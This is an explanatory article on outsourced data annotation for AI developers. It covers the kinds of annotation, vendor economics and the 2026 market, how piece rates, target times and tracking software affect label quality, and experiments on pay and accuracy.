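# Outsourced data annotation for machine learning: pay, label quality and volume

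## Who labels data for AI developers, and who pays whom

Data annotation is the work of adding human judgements or human-written text to items of data, such as photographs, social media posts or questions typed into a chatbot. The annotations are used to train or test machine-learning systems. AI developers need very large numbers of annotations and buy many of them from outside companies. The buyer is the developer or research group that orders and uses the annotations, the vendor is the company that recruits people and sells their output, and the annotator is the person who does the work, usually a contractor.

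Vendors mostly pay annotators either a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per completed item regardless of how long it takes, or an hourly wage with a target time for finishing each item. Both reward speed. Counting finished items is easy, but checking their quality requires someone to redo part of the work, and competent people disagree about what a good annotation would be for some items. A buyer can therefore receive its full order on time and at the agreed price without knowing how good the annotations are.

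### Four kinds of annotation

The class label is the simplest kind of annotation. An annotator reads a comment such as "people like you should stay off the roads" and labels it as harassment, threat or neither. The developer collects thousands of these labeled comments and trains a classifier on them. In this process, called supervised training, the system receives each input with the output it should give, and the training procedure adjusts the system until its own outputs come close.

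Chatbots need other kinds of annotation. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord kept my whole deposit because of a scuffed wall. Can he do that?" An annotator who knows some housing law can write the reply the chatbot should give, perhaps two hundred words on the difference between damage and ordinary wear. Developers also use this written model answer for supervised training, in this case of the chatbot itself.

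The annotator may instead read two replies from the chatbot and pick the better one. One might be curt and correct, and the other friendly, longer and wrong about how long the landlord has to return the money. The choice is a preference label. Choosing usually takes less time than writing an answer, and someone can recognise a good reply without being able to write one.

A rubric is a marking scheme for a single prompt. For the tenant's question, it might give three points for separating damage from wear and two for advising the tenant to ask for an itemised list in writing, and deduct four for citing a law that does not exist. A human or machine grader can then score any reply, including replies from models built after the annotator wrote the rubric. This makes rubrics useful for test sets, which developers keep out of training and use to measure the finished model. Developers also use rubric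 scores as a training signal. Class labels, model answers and preference labels can also serve as the answer key in a test set.

Preference labels usually reach the chatbot by a detour. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any reply a numerical score, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards replies that score highly. What connects the scores to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

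$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers reply *A* to reply *B*, given the prompt *x*, depends only on the gap between the replies' scores *r*. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when *A* scores two points higher. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore reflect anything that regularly sways those choices, including length and tone as well as accuracy.

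### From buyer to reviewer

Suppose a developer orders 50,000 comparisons like the tenant's, at $6 for each one it accepts. The vendor delivers them in batches. The developer rechecks part of each batch, pays for the batch if it passes, and sends it back if it doesn't.

The vendor hires annotators at $30 an hour, with a target time of six minutes per comparison. At that pace, each comparison costs the vendor $3. The vendor also pays a reviewer, often an experienced annotator from the same project, $36 an hour to check one comparison in five. Each check takes three minutes, so review adds an average of 36 cents per comparison. That leaves the vendor $2.64 of the $6 the buyer pays per comparison to cover recruitment, software and any work the buyer rejects.

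Some contracts charge by the hour instead. The vendor might bill the buyer $45 for each hour an annotator works, pay the annotator $30 and keep $15 as its margin. Ten comparisons, which take an hour at the planned pace, then cost the buyer $45 rather than $60, but the buyer carries the risk that annotators work more slowly than planned. When the buyer pays per item, the vendor carries that risk, unless it stops paying annotators once the target time runs out, which shifts the risk to them. The two kinds of contract give vendors different incentives for speed and quality.

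Current advertisements for annotators offer both piece rates and hourly pay. *Record Videos at Home for AI*, a listing on the job board AITraining.jobs, offers people in 18 countries a flat $70 from the vendor Mindrift for a set of short videos made with an iPhone and a television. This is strictly data collection rather than annotation, but the pay works like a piece rate. Another AITraining.jobs listing, *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert*, is for an independent contractor at a firm called Weekday, paid $50 to $60 an hour for about ten hours a week. The same page advertises a job with the vendor micro1 evaluating prompts and responses for $40 to $70 an hour.

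Contracting is common but not universal. Sama, a San Francisco company, employed staff at its own centres in Kenya and Uganda. It also worked with partner centres in India, which put another organisation between the buyer and the annotators. In either arrangement, the annotators' contracts are with the vendor or its partner, and the buyer may never learn their names.

### Why developers buy from outside

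Developers use vendors largely because they need many annotators for a short time. Fifty thousand comparisons at six minutes each take 5,000 hours. A developer that wanted them within two weeks would need about 63 people working full time, and would then have no work for them. A vendor with several buyers can move those people to another project or, if they are contractors, stop offering them work.

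Outsourcing also lets a buyer that spreads its orders among vendors drop one quickly without halting its own training. In June 2025 OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in the vendor and hired its founder. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was already winding down its reliance on Scale, so Meta's investment may not have been the whole cause. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of the company's data needs.

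Annotation can also require skills that few developers have on staff. A chatbot that answers in forty languages needs annotators for each one. Professional work requires an even wider range of skills. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a vendor that sells this kind of expertise, so the count also promotes his business. The difficulty is real, though, because a developer has little reason to keep a tax accountant, a cardiologist and a structural engineer on the payroll for a few weeks of writing rubrics.

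### The market in late 2026

Annotation used to be mostly low-wage general labelling that almost anyone could do after brief instructions. Expert work has since grown alongside it. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) describes professionals who review AI-generated work, evaluate responses or demonstrate how they approach a problem, often for $100 an hour or more, and dates the surge in such jobs to 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys in October, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

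Some annotators take the work for reasons other than the hourly rate. The annotators in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees working a second job in the evenings, and recent advanced-degree graduates struggling to find a first job.

Four hundred dollars is the top of a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that vendors advertise on their public job boards, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying vendor in a typical kind of work advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and that of Volga Partners $24. Counting roles anywhere in the world, the lowest median in that category was $12, at Welo Data, partly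 because Welo Data and Surge AI hire in different countries. Narrower fields show large gaps too:

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

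These gaps probably overstate how differently vendors pay for the same task. "Finance and accounting" covers both people who value derivatives and people who check invoices, and a vendor recruiting the first group will show a higher median than one recruiting the second. The figures are also advertised rates. An annotator's income depends just as much on how many hours of work the vendor offers, whether it pays for training and entry tests, and how it handles items that run over their target time.

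Mercor's growth has been the most publicized. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody put its network at more than five million experts. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that investors had valued it at $10 billion thirteen months earlier, in a $350 million round. Some of the new money went to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor has not said how much. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, a Wall Street Journal report on the class actions that workers brought after a data breach. AI laboratories have been the main buyers of expert data so far, but Mercor now also wants to sell to ordinary companies by building tests from their workflows and training models to do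 better on them.

Foody also said in July that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion the month before, a figure that Riley repeats. Even if Mercor paid all of that to its five million experts, they would average about $400 each per year. Most of them must therefore work for Mercor rarely or not at all, so the five million figure is a better guide to how many people the company can call on than to how many it employs at any one time.

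News that Sama was closing came one day before Mercor's announcement. Sama's Nairobi workers had labelled and moderated data that Meta used to train AI systems, under a contract whose value Sama did not disclose (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). After Meta ended the contract and Sama tried unsuccessfully to keep the work, Sama gave notice in April 2026 that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors that TIME reviewed (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

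Those two days of news are thin evidence that cheap labelling is giving way to expert work. Sama blamed lawsuits, it had lost a very large client months before, and the rate card still lists plenty of vendors that advertise $12 to $20 an hour. Sama's end does illustrate how much a vendor can depend on a single buyer, and what can happen to annotators when that buyer leaves. Former moderators in Nairobi say the work did them lasting psychological harm, and their legal case depends on whether Meta can disclaim responsibility because Sama employed them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports a complaint by the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, that this arrangement leaves workers pursuing a contractor. Sama has been in liquidation since November.

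## Piece rates and target times: why faster work pays more

Vendors that advertise an hourly rate, such as $20, differ in how they treat an item that takes twice as long as usual. Some pay for the extra time. Others stop paying at a time limit, or drop annotators who go over it too often, so annotators can lose pay or work by taking more care.

### Four ways to pay for the same label

A hypothetical annotator labels social media comments as harassment, threat or neither. She gets 80% of the labels right when she spends 60 seconds on each comment, and 92% when she spends 120 seconds and has time to reread the comment and look up the slang. These figures and the pay rates that follow are invented.

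At a piece rate of $0.50 a comment, she earns $30 an hour by working quickly and $15 by working carefully.

Plain hourly pay covers all the time she works, however many comments she finishes. At $20 an hour, she earns $20 at either speed.

Hourly pay with a target time can look the same in an advertisement as ordinary hourly pay, but the vendor also enforces a time limit on each item. It may stop paying when the time runs out, send warnings or remove slow annotators from the project. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour, but the vendor pays for at most 90 seconds per comment. An annotator who works quickly enough to stay within the limit still earns $20 an hour, while one who works carefully and takes 120 seconds per comment earns $15.

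A quality bonus is extra pay, added to any of these, for an annotator whose measured quality passes a set mark. Suppose the vendor pays $20 an hour, plus $4 for every hour in which at least 90% of her labels are right, and that it can somehow check her accuracy. She then earns $24 an hour if she works carefully enough to reach 90%, and $20 if she rushes and falls short.

| Form of pay | Quick work, per hour | Careful work, per hour | Vendor's cost per quick label | Vendor's cost per careful label |
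|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of $0.50 | $30 | $15 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $20 an hour | $20 | $20 | $0.33 | $0.67 |
| $20 an hour, pay stops at 90 seconds an item | $20 | $15 | $0.33 | $0.50 |
| $20 an hour plus a $4 quality bonus | $20 | $24 | $0.33 | $0.80 |

Under the piece rate, the vendor pays the same for a careful label as for a careless one, so an annotator who works carefully earns half as much. Plain hourly pay shifts that loss to the vendor, who pays twice as much for each careful label. The bonus works here only because the base pay is hourly. If the same $4 were added to the piece rate, careful work would earn $19, still far below the $30 for careless work.

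### Why hurrying pays

The case against piece rates rests on four premises:

1. Care takes time.
2. Pay depends on the number of items.
3. The vendor and the buyer see few of the errors.
4. An error that nobody sees costs the annotator nothing.

If all four hold, an annotator earns more per hour by taking less care. Economists call this moral hazard: one party pays for effort it cannot observe, and the other gains by supplying less of it. Even an honest annotator may notice that she earns least in the hours when she rereads comments.

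The annotator would still earn more by hurrying even if the vendor caught every wrong label and refused to pay for it. In an hour of quick work she finishes 60 comments, gets 48 right and earns $24. In an hour of careful work she finishes 30, gets 27.6 right on average and earns $13.80. Withholding pay for errors gives her a reason to produce as many correct labels per hour as possible. When care takes twice as long, it would have to more than double her accuracy to raise that number, which is impossible if she starts at 80%.

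The vendor therefore has to charge her more for an error than it would have paid for the item. Quick work produces 12 errors an hour and careful work 2.4, so care saves her 9.6 penalties and costs her $15 in piece-rate pay. If *q* is the chance that somebody detects a given error and *F* is the fine, careful work wins only when

$$qF > \frac{30 - 15}{12 - 2.4} \approx 1.56$$

The expected penalty for each error, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed about $1.56, roughly three times the price of the item. If a reviewer checks one comment in five and misses nothing, the fine must be more than $7.81, the pay for over fifteen comments. If the reviewer checks one in fifty, it must be more than $78. Few people would label comments for 50 cents each on those terms, especially if they suspected that the reviewer was sometimes wrong.

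The threshold depends on the invented accuracies. If hurrying lowered accuracy more, so that 60% of quick labels and 99% of careful ones were right, careful work would pay more only once the expected penalty exceeded about 63 cents an error, which is still more than the item's price.

### One task that counts and one that doesn't

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a factory worker who is expected to produce many goods of high quality. If the employer can count the goods but not judge them, a piece rate may raise volume at the expense of quality. Another example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and therefore stops teaching what the tests leave out.

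A stripped-down version of their model fits annotation closely. The annotator divides her attention between volume, *v*, and care, *c*. Her effort costs her *C*, which depends only on the total attention she gives. The vendor pays a fixed wage *β* plus a rate *α* for volume:

$$\text{net benefit} = \beta + \alpha v - C(v + c)$$

Moving a minute from care to volume makes her work no harder or easier, but it raises her pay whenever *α* is above zero. Even a very small piece rate therefore gives her a reason to move every minute to volume. When *α* is zero, she gains nothing by neglecting care, so she may as well divide her time as the vendor asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

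Real annotators don't stop taking care altogether to earn an extra tenth of a cent. The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that a minute spent on care is as tiring as a minute spent on volume, when many people would find an hour of rushed clicking worse than an hour of reading. A more general result from the paper is easier to apply. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for other parts that compete for the same time. A piece rate is therefore safer for class labels, which a buyer can check cheaply against known answers, than for long legal answers, which only another lawyer can assess.

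A fixed wage gives the annotator no financial reason to do more than she would have done anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer who cannot reward the work directly can instead restrict what else workers do during working hours. They also expect people who work from home to have more of their pay tied to performance, because the employer has less control over how they spend the day. Annotators often work from home, which is a reason to pay them by results, but the quality of their work is hard to measure, which is a reason not to. Vendors have commonly responded by paying by the hour and using software to track what annotators do on their computers.

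### Where the argument can fail

Many annotators care about doing the work properly, and an error bothers them even if nobody else sees it. As a rough guide, the annotator in the example stays careful under the piece rate if avoiding an error is worth at least $1.56 to her, the same figure as for the fine. Some people would give up that much, but over a 30-hour week the lost income comes to $450, which is a lot to ask of someone who took the job to cover the rent. Under plain hourly pay she loses no income by being careful, so a vendor that relies on conscientiousness will get more of it by paying for time.

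A stronger objection is that annotators fear losing the project, so penalties need not be small. If removal would cost an annotator $3,000 in earnings she could not replace elsewhere, careful work would pay more than quick work even if only one error in about 1,900 led to removal. At 12 errors an hour, that is one removal for about every 160 hours of quick work. Occasional checks might be enough to sustain this threat, whereas no vendor could collect a $3,000 fine.

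Whether the threat of removal protects quality depends on what annotators think will get them removed. Content moderators at GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters to Google, had to maintain 97% accuracy, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). That ties the job to quality, provided someone can say which answers are right. The evidence from other vendors is less encouraging. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them logged in to Surge AI's platform one morning and found no tasks and a support button that no longer worked. He wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped, and expected never to find out. An unexplained dismissal gives the remaining annotators no guidance about quality. On some Mercor projects,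 managers threatened to remove people who did not finish quickly enough, so the same fear pushed annotators to work faster.

The threat is also weaker when the project is likely to end soon. Dzieza's feature describes a Mercor annotator, who goes by the name Katya, whose first project was paused two days after she joined and cancelled a few days later. Someone in her position has little future income to lose from that project, although she may still worry that the vendor won't offer her another.

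Some annotators are both fast and accurate. A lawyer who handles tenancy disputes every week can spot a false statement about deposits in seconds, while a newcomer would need ten minutes and might still miss it. Piece rates have an advantage over hourly pay here because they reward this skill and attract people who have it. Some of these annotators do well under the present system. Dzieza, who spoke to a playwright making $10,000 a month, attributes such earnings to speed, luck and the right expertise.

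Even skilled annotators are tempted to hurry. Suppose an experienced annotator gets 95% of comments right at 60 seconds each and 88% at 40. At $0.50 a comment, she earns $30 an hour at the slower pace and $45 at the faster one. She is more accurate than most of her colleagues at either speed, but hurrying still earns her more and gives the buyer less accurate labels. Comparing annotators with one another can hide this effect, because the fastest people on a project may well be the most skilled and therefore the most accurate, even though each would make fewer errors by slowing down. Comparing the same person's work at two speeds avoids this problem. Where extra time would not improve the label, as with a photograph that plainly shows a cat, a piece rate does no harm.

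Hourly pay allows a different abuse. An annotator at home can bill for time she spent making lunch, or stretch a two-minute item to four. If the annotator from the example finishes 15 comments an hour instead of 30, a label that should cost the vendor 67 cents costs $1.33 without being any better. A Mercor spokeswoman told a reporter that the company's time-tracking software ensures that contractors work during the hours they bill and do not use AI to do the job, according to an article reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

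Hourly pay is supposed to remove the incentive to rush, but tracking software can bring it back. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes matching images and writing prompts for an unnamed platform that required him to install a program to track his time and score his productivity. He didn't mind the time tracking, since he thought people would game any system of self-reporting. He objected to the productivity score because it treated mouse movement as work. A few seconds of stillness counted against him, and annotators who scored below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. He began moving the mouse while he read, and eventually stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos, even those he could have done well.

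This is one person's account of one platform, but it shows how reading, which was not measured, lost out to a part of the job that was measured but worth nothing to the buyer. The annotator also avoided the tasks that needed the most attention and left them to people who cared less about the score, a loss that a check of finished labels would miss.

### Hourly pay against the clock

Target times are harder to analyse because they combine hourly pay with a piece rate. The vendor pays the annotator on $20 an hour for her time up to 90 seconds a comment, so within that limit she gains nothing by hurrying. A comment that takes longer earns her 50 cents whether she spends two minutes on it or ten, so she is on a piece rate for the comments that need the most care.

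A generous target therefore does little harm, since it discourages idling and leaves honest annotators enough time for most items. A tight target lowers the pay for careful work. If the vendor cuts the target from 90 seconds to 60, an annotator who works carefully and takes two minutes a comment earns $10 an hour, although the advertised rate is still $20. When most comments need 40 seconds and a few need five minutes, a 60-second target may look comfortable to a manager who sees only the mean, but the annotator earns less than the advertised rate whenever she works on a hard comment.

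If a vendor enforces the target by removing annotators who miss it, without capping their pay, an annotator can also stop the clock and keep working unpaid. Her labels stay good, and her record shows that she met the target.

Some of Mercor's annotators did this, according to Dzieza. Nearly everyone he interviewed said that demands rose, time allowances shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Katya's first project involved writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Her third was almost identical, but she also had to find prompts that would make the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. A former television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris had his time tracked to the second by a program called Insightful. The vendor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if he went a few minutes without typing, it displayed a message asking whether he was working.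 Chris saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target on a tricky task and hoped it would be all right, and the next day they were gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read the instructions, and when he reached the target time he stopped the clock and kept working for free.

Another annotator, a retail expert, was trying to make models fail with requests for inventory dashboards. Her target fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. At the last target, anyone who still needed eight hours and hid the excess would have earned 44% of the agreed hourly rate. She too turned the tracking off, and she got help from chatbots, which the vendors forbid.

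Dzieza gives a commercial explanation for falling target times. An AI developer changes its instructions, the tasks take longer than the vendor estimated when it quoted a price, and the vendor cuts pay or asks people to speed up. People also get faster with practice, and a vendor that set eight hours for a new kind of task might reasonably ask for less after a month. But that explanation fits this work poorly, because the models that annotators were trying to defeat kept improving. A linguist in Dzieza's feature went from three or four successful rubrics a week to one at best, as did the others on the project.

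When annotators work unpaid off the clock to protect the quality of the data, they also make the vendor's time records inaccurate. If people who need six hours record three and a half, then three and a half hours looks like enough. A manager who relies on these records has no reason to raise the target time and may think it can be lowered again.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is contracted by project and can be extended, paused or stopped at any time as the client's needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. That fairly answers the complaints about sudden cancellations, but not those about shrinking targets. The companies say they need the tracking software to record hours accurately and to stop annotators from using AI. Both aims are legitimate, but neither requires a target so short that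 people switch the software off.

Dzieza's interviews are good evidence that some annotators worked under this pressure, but not of how common it was across the company. The company says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, and those with complaints are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. No one in the feature measured whether the data got worse.

### Three minutes to check an answer

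Google's contracted raters had much shorter time limits. Alba (2023) spoke to six of them for *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* and reviewed documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer from Bard. The raters worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. At that wage, a rater earns 70 cents for a three-minute audit. The answers covered subjects including medication doses and state laws, and raters were not required to have any expertise in them.

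The instructions made the job more feasible by limiting how much checking raters had to do. Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. Under the guidelines, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One example in the guidelines concerned the evidence a rater might use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rater can find a dose on a reputable website in three minutes, but probably won't notice in that time that the answer ignores the patient's kidney disease if they have never heard that it matters.

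Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions, and Accenture declined to discuss its client's work.

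Google replied that some of the raters who worried about accuracy might have been rating other things, such as tone and presentation, and that their ratings did not directly change the model's output. It also had other ways of improving accuracy. Three minutes may be plenty if the buyer only wants to know which of two answers is friendlier. But a rater who prefers an answer for its tone also favours whatever claims it contains. A short limit therefore suits a narrow question as long as nobody later treats the rating as a judgement of the whole answer.

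Time limits were still an issue two years later, when GlobalLogic was supplying raters for Google's newer AI products. Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, mentions strict timers of about five minutes a task. It puts pay at roughly $28 to $32 an hour for raters GlobalLogic hired directly and $18 to $22 for those who came through staffing agencies. Fraizer puts the starting wage for generalists lower, at $16, and describes a team whose managers said its workload would rise after layoffs.

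Suppose one rater faced both a five-minute timer and the 97% accuracy rule for content moderators. In an eight-hour day, she could finish 96 items and get no more than two wrong. Meeting the time limit would require speed, which makes it harder to be accurate. The timer would influence her more because it runs on every item, while her accuracy score depends on the few that someone rechecks. She would know at once when she had exceeded the time limit but might never hear about a wrong answer.

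GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. It made a similar statement in 2023 about its other suppliers, which it said decided the hours and tasks. Google may well be legally correct, but users of the chatbot still can't tell from its response whether five minutes was long enough.

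The broadest evidence on that question comes from Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 longer interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the CWA, carried out the research with TechEquity, an advocacy group. More than half of the respondents who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. But 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they hadn't been adequately trained, so they may have run short of time partly because they didn't understand the guidelines.

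About two thirds of respondents also waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker reported $15 an hour for 29 paid hours. Adding three unpaid hours of waiting would lower that to $13.59 for each hour at the computer. Because this kind of hourly pay covers only the time when a task is on the screen, it gives workers a reason to take tasks as soon as they appear. Katya and her colleagues did this at Mercor, working as fast as they could while a bar on the screen showed the supply running out.

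A union trying to organise these workers has an interest in the result, and 160 people who chose to answer are not a random sample. The question also asked for an opinion, and although annotators can tell when they have submitted something they wanted to check, they are less able to tell whether checking would have changed it. Salomons, who used to tell the staff he supervised to check their work two or three times, thought within hours of starting that time limits were a "crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy, but he never saw what happened to his answers. To measure how the limits affect accuracy, a buyer would have to give comparable items to comparable annotators, with and without a time limit, and score the results.

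## Experiments on pay and annotation quality

A vendor can try to improve its annotations by raising the pay rate, paying per hour instead of per item, or adding a bonus for accurate work. An experiment on one of these changes provides little evidence about the other two. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for small sums. Requesters, who post the tasks and pay for them, can reject bad work without paying for it.

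### Higher rates

In an experiment published in 2009, Mason and Watts asked people to put shuffled traffic-camera images in order. They assigned each participant to one of three pay levels and let participants choose how much to do. People on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate, according to a Penn Gazette account of a talk by Watts. The Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), which summarises the published paper, describes it as a fixed payment for each completed task. The result is therefore probably about larger piece rates, not quality bonuses.

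We would not expect higher piece rates to improve quality, since doubling the rate doubles the pay for hurried and careful work alike. Mason and Watts gave a psychological explanation: people on higher pay also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people paid less.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found, by contrast, that workers did better on two tasks when they were paid more. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and asked 1,000 workers to proofread it. The base pay was 50 cents, and some workers learned after accepting the task that they would get another dollar however well they did. Those workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got only the base pay. In another task, workers judged whether pairs of images were identical or slightly different, and those paid $1.50 got more pairs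 right than those paid 50 cents.

Ho and colleagues think that workers saw even the flat payment as conditional, so a larger payment gave them more reason to make sure they got it. A worker whose work is rejected loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating, which other requesters look at, and nobody had told the proofreaders how many mistakes they needed to find. The researchers tested this explanation by promising some workers their base pay if they found a single mistake, and every article had one in its first few lines. Among workers with no bonus, this promise lowered the number of mistakes found by 1.5, slightly more than the extra dollar had raised it.

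Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier experiments either found the task easy or had instructions that made the requester's expectations clear, so higher pay gave them no reason to do more. This may explain why Mason and Watts saw no improvement. For a vendor, the implication is that a raise is more likely to improve quality if annotators believe that someone will look at their work and that they could lose the money.

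### By the item, by the mark or by the minute

Mao and colleagues varied what workers were paid for while keeping their earnings roughly the same. The task came from Planet Hunters, a volunteer project to find planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured each star's brightness about every half hour, and a planet passing in front of its star makes the brightness dip. Participants looked at a graph covering about 35 days and drew a box around any dip that might be a planet. Noise can hide a small planet's dip, so even a careful person will miss some real dips and mark some false ones.

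The researchers could score the answers because 250 of their 1,000 graphs had simulated planets added to real telescope data. They measured precision, the share of a worker's marks that fell on a planet's dip, and recall, the share of those dips that the worker marked. Workers earned a fixed sum per graph, per mark or per minute, regardless of accuracy.

In a pilot with over 200 workers, the researchers set the three rates so that anyone who worked like the volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour. Workers on the per-graph rate worked twice as fast as the volunteers and earned $8.06 an hour. Those on the per-mark rate also worked faster than the volunteers, drew 57% more marks per graph and earned $10.99 an hour. The researchers then cut both rates and repeated the experiment with 356 new workers. The cost per graph in the table is calculated from their figures.

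| Pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall | Earnings per hour | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents a graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 | 3.3 cents |
| 1.97 cents a mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 | 3.7 cents |
| 8 cents a minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 | 4.6 cents |
| None (volunteers) | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | – | – |

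Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid a piece rate, found more of the planets and made fewer false marks, but they cost 40% more per graph. On the hardest graphs, the piece-rate workers missed far more planets than the volunteers or the workers paid per mark did.

Payment per mark produced the most marks and the lowest precision. Mao and colleagues point out that workers need not have been dishonest, since a person who earns two cents for each dip they mark may see more of them. A buyer that paid annotators for each error they found in a chatbot's answer could likewise expect more reported errors and lower precision.

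The differences might have been larger without limits on how people worked. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, could draw no more than eight boxes on it, and had to leave the task after three minutes of inactivity. Even so, workers paid by the minute were idle for 15% of their time, against 10% for the others. The purely selfish worker of economic theory would have gone to the limits the researchers set, but most people stayed well within them. Many told the researchers that they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared rejection, and others didn't want to hand in bad data.

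Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort than they did under a piece rate when they were paid by quota, receiving money only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks.

In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) followed 59 students in Shenzhen who spent 17 working days typing survey answers into a computer. The students believed it was an ordinary internship. For the first seven days, each earned 50 yuan a day. After that, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, less a fine for errors if a supervisor checked their work. Supervisors checked half of the morning shift each day but only a tenth of the afternoon shift. Another firm had already typed in and checked the same questionnaires, so the researchers could count every error, including those the supervisors never saw.

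| Checking | Words per day, daily wage | Words per day, piece rate | Error rate, daily wage | Error rate, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student in ten | 14,200 | 15,900 | 3.54% | 3.69% |
| One student in two | 11,300 | 12,200 | 3.54% | 3.37% |

With light checking, the students typed more and made more errors, as the theory of piece rates predicts, but they made only about three extra mistakes in every 2,000 words. With heavy checking and fines, they typed a little more and made fewer errors.

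Every student moved to the piece rate on the same day, so some of the extra output may have come from practice. The difference between the shifts is better evidence because both had the same amount of practice, but the heavily checked students all worked in the morning, so time of day may also have played a part. Heywood and colleagues conclude that employers need not fear piece rates if they monitor the work enough. That is reasonable for typing, which a supervisor can compare with the original page, but less practical for a legal annotation project, where checking half the annotators every day would take a second team of lawyers.

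Piece rates may also improve quality by making workers think that someone is checking their work. In laboratory and field experiments, Al-Ubaydli and Andersen found that a piece rate could raise both quantity and quality more than a fixed wage did. Workers did not know how well the employer could monitor them, and took the piece rate as a sign that it could. An annotator who has worked on a project for a month without having an item returned would probably stop believing that anyone is checking.

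### Bonuses for accuracy

Ho and colleagues offered some proofreaders a $1 bonus on top of base pay if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These proofreaders found 1.3 more mistakes than those with no bonus, the same gain as from the unconditional dollar. Because only some of them earned the bonus, the average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50. In the image task, the bonus produced better work than every other form of pay, including an unconditional $1.50.

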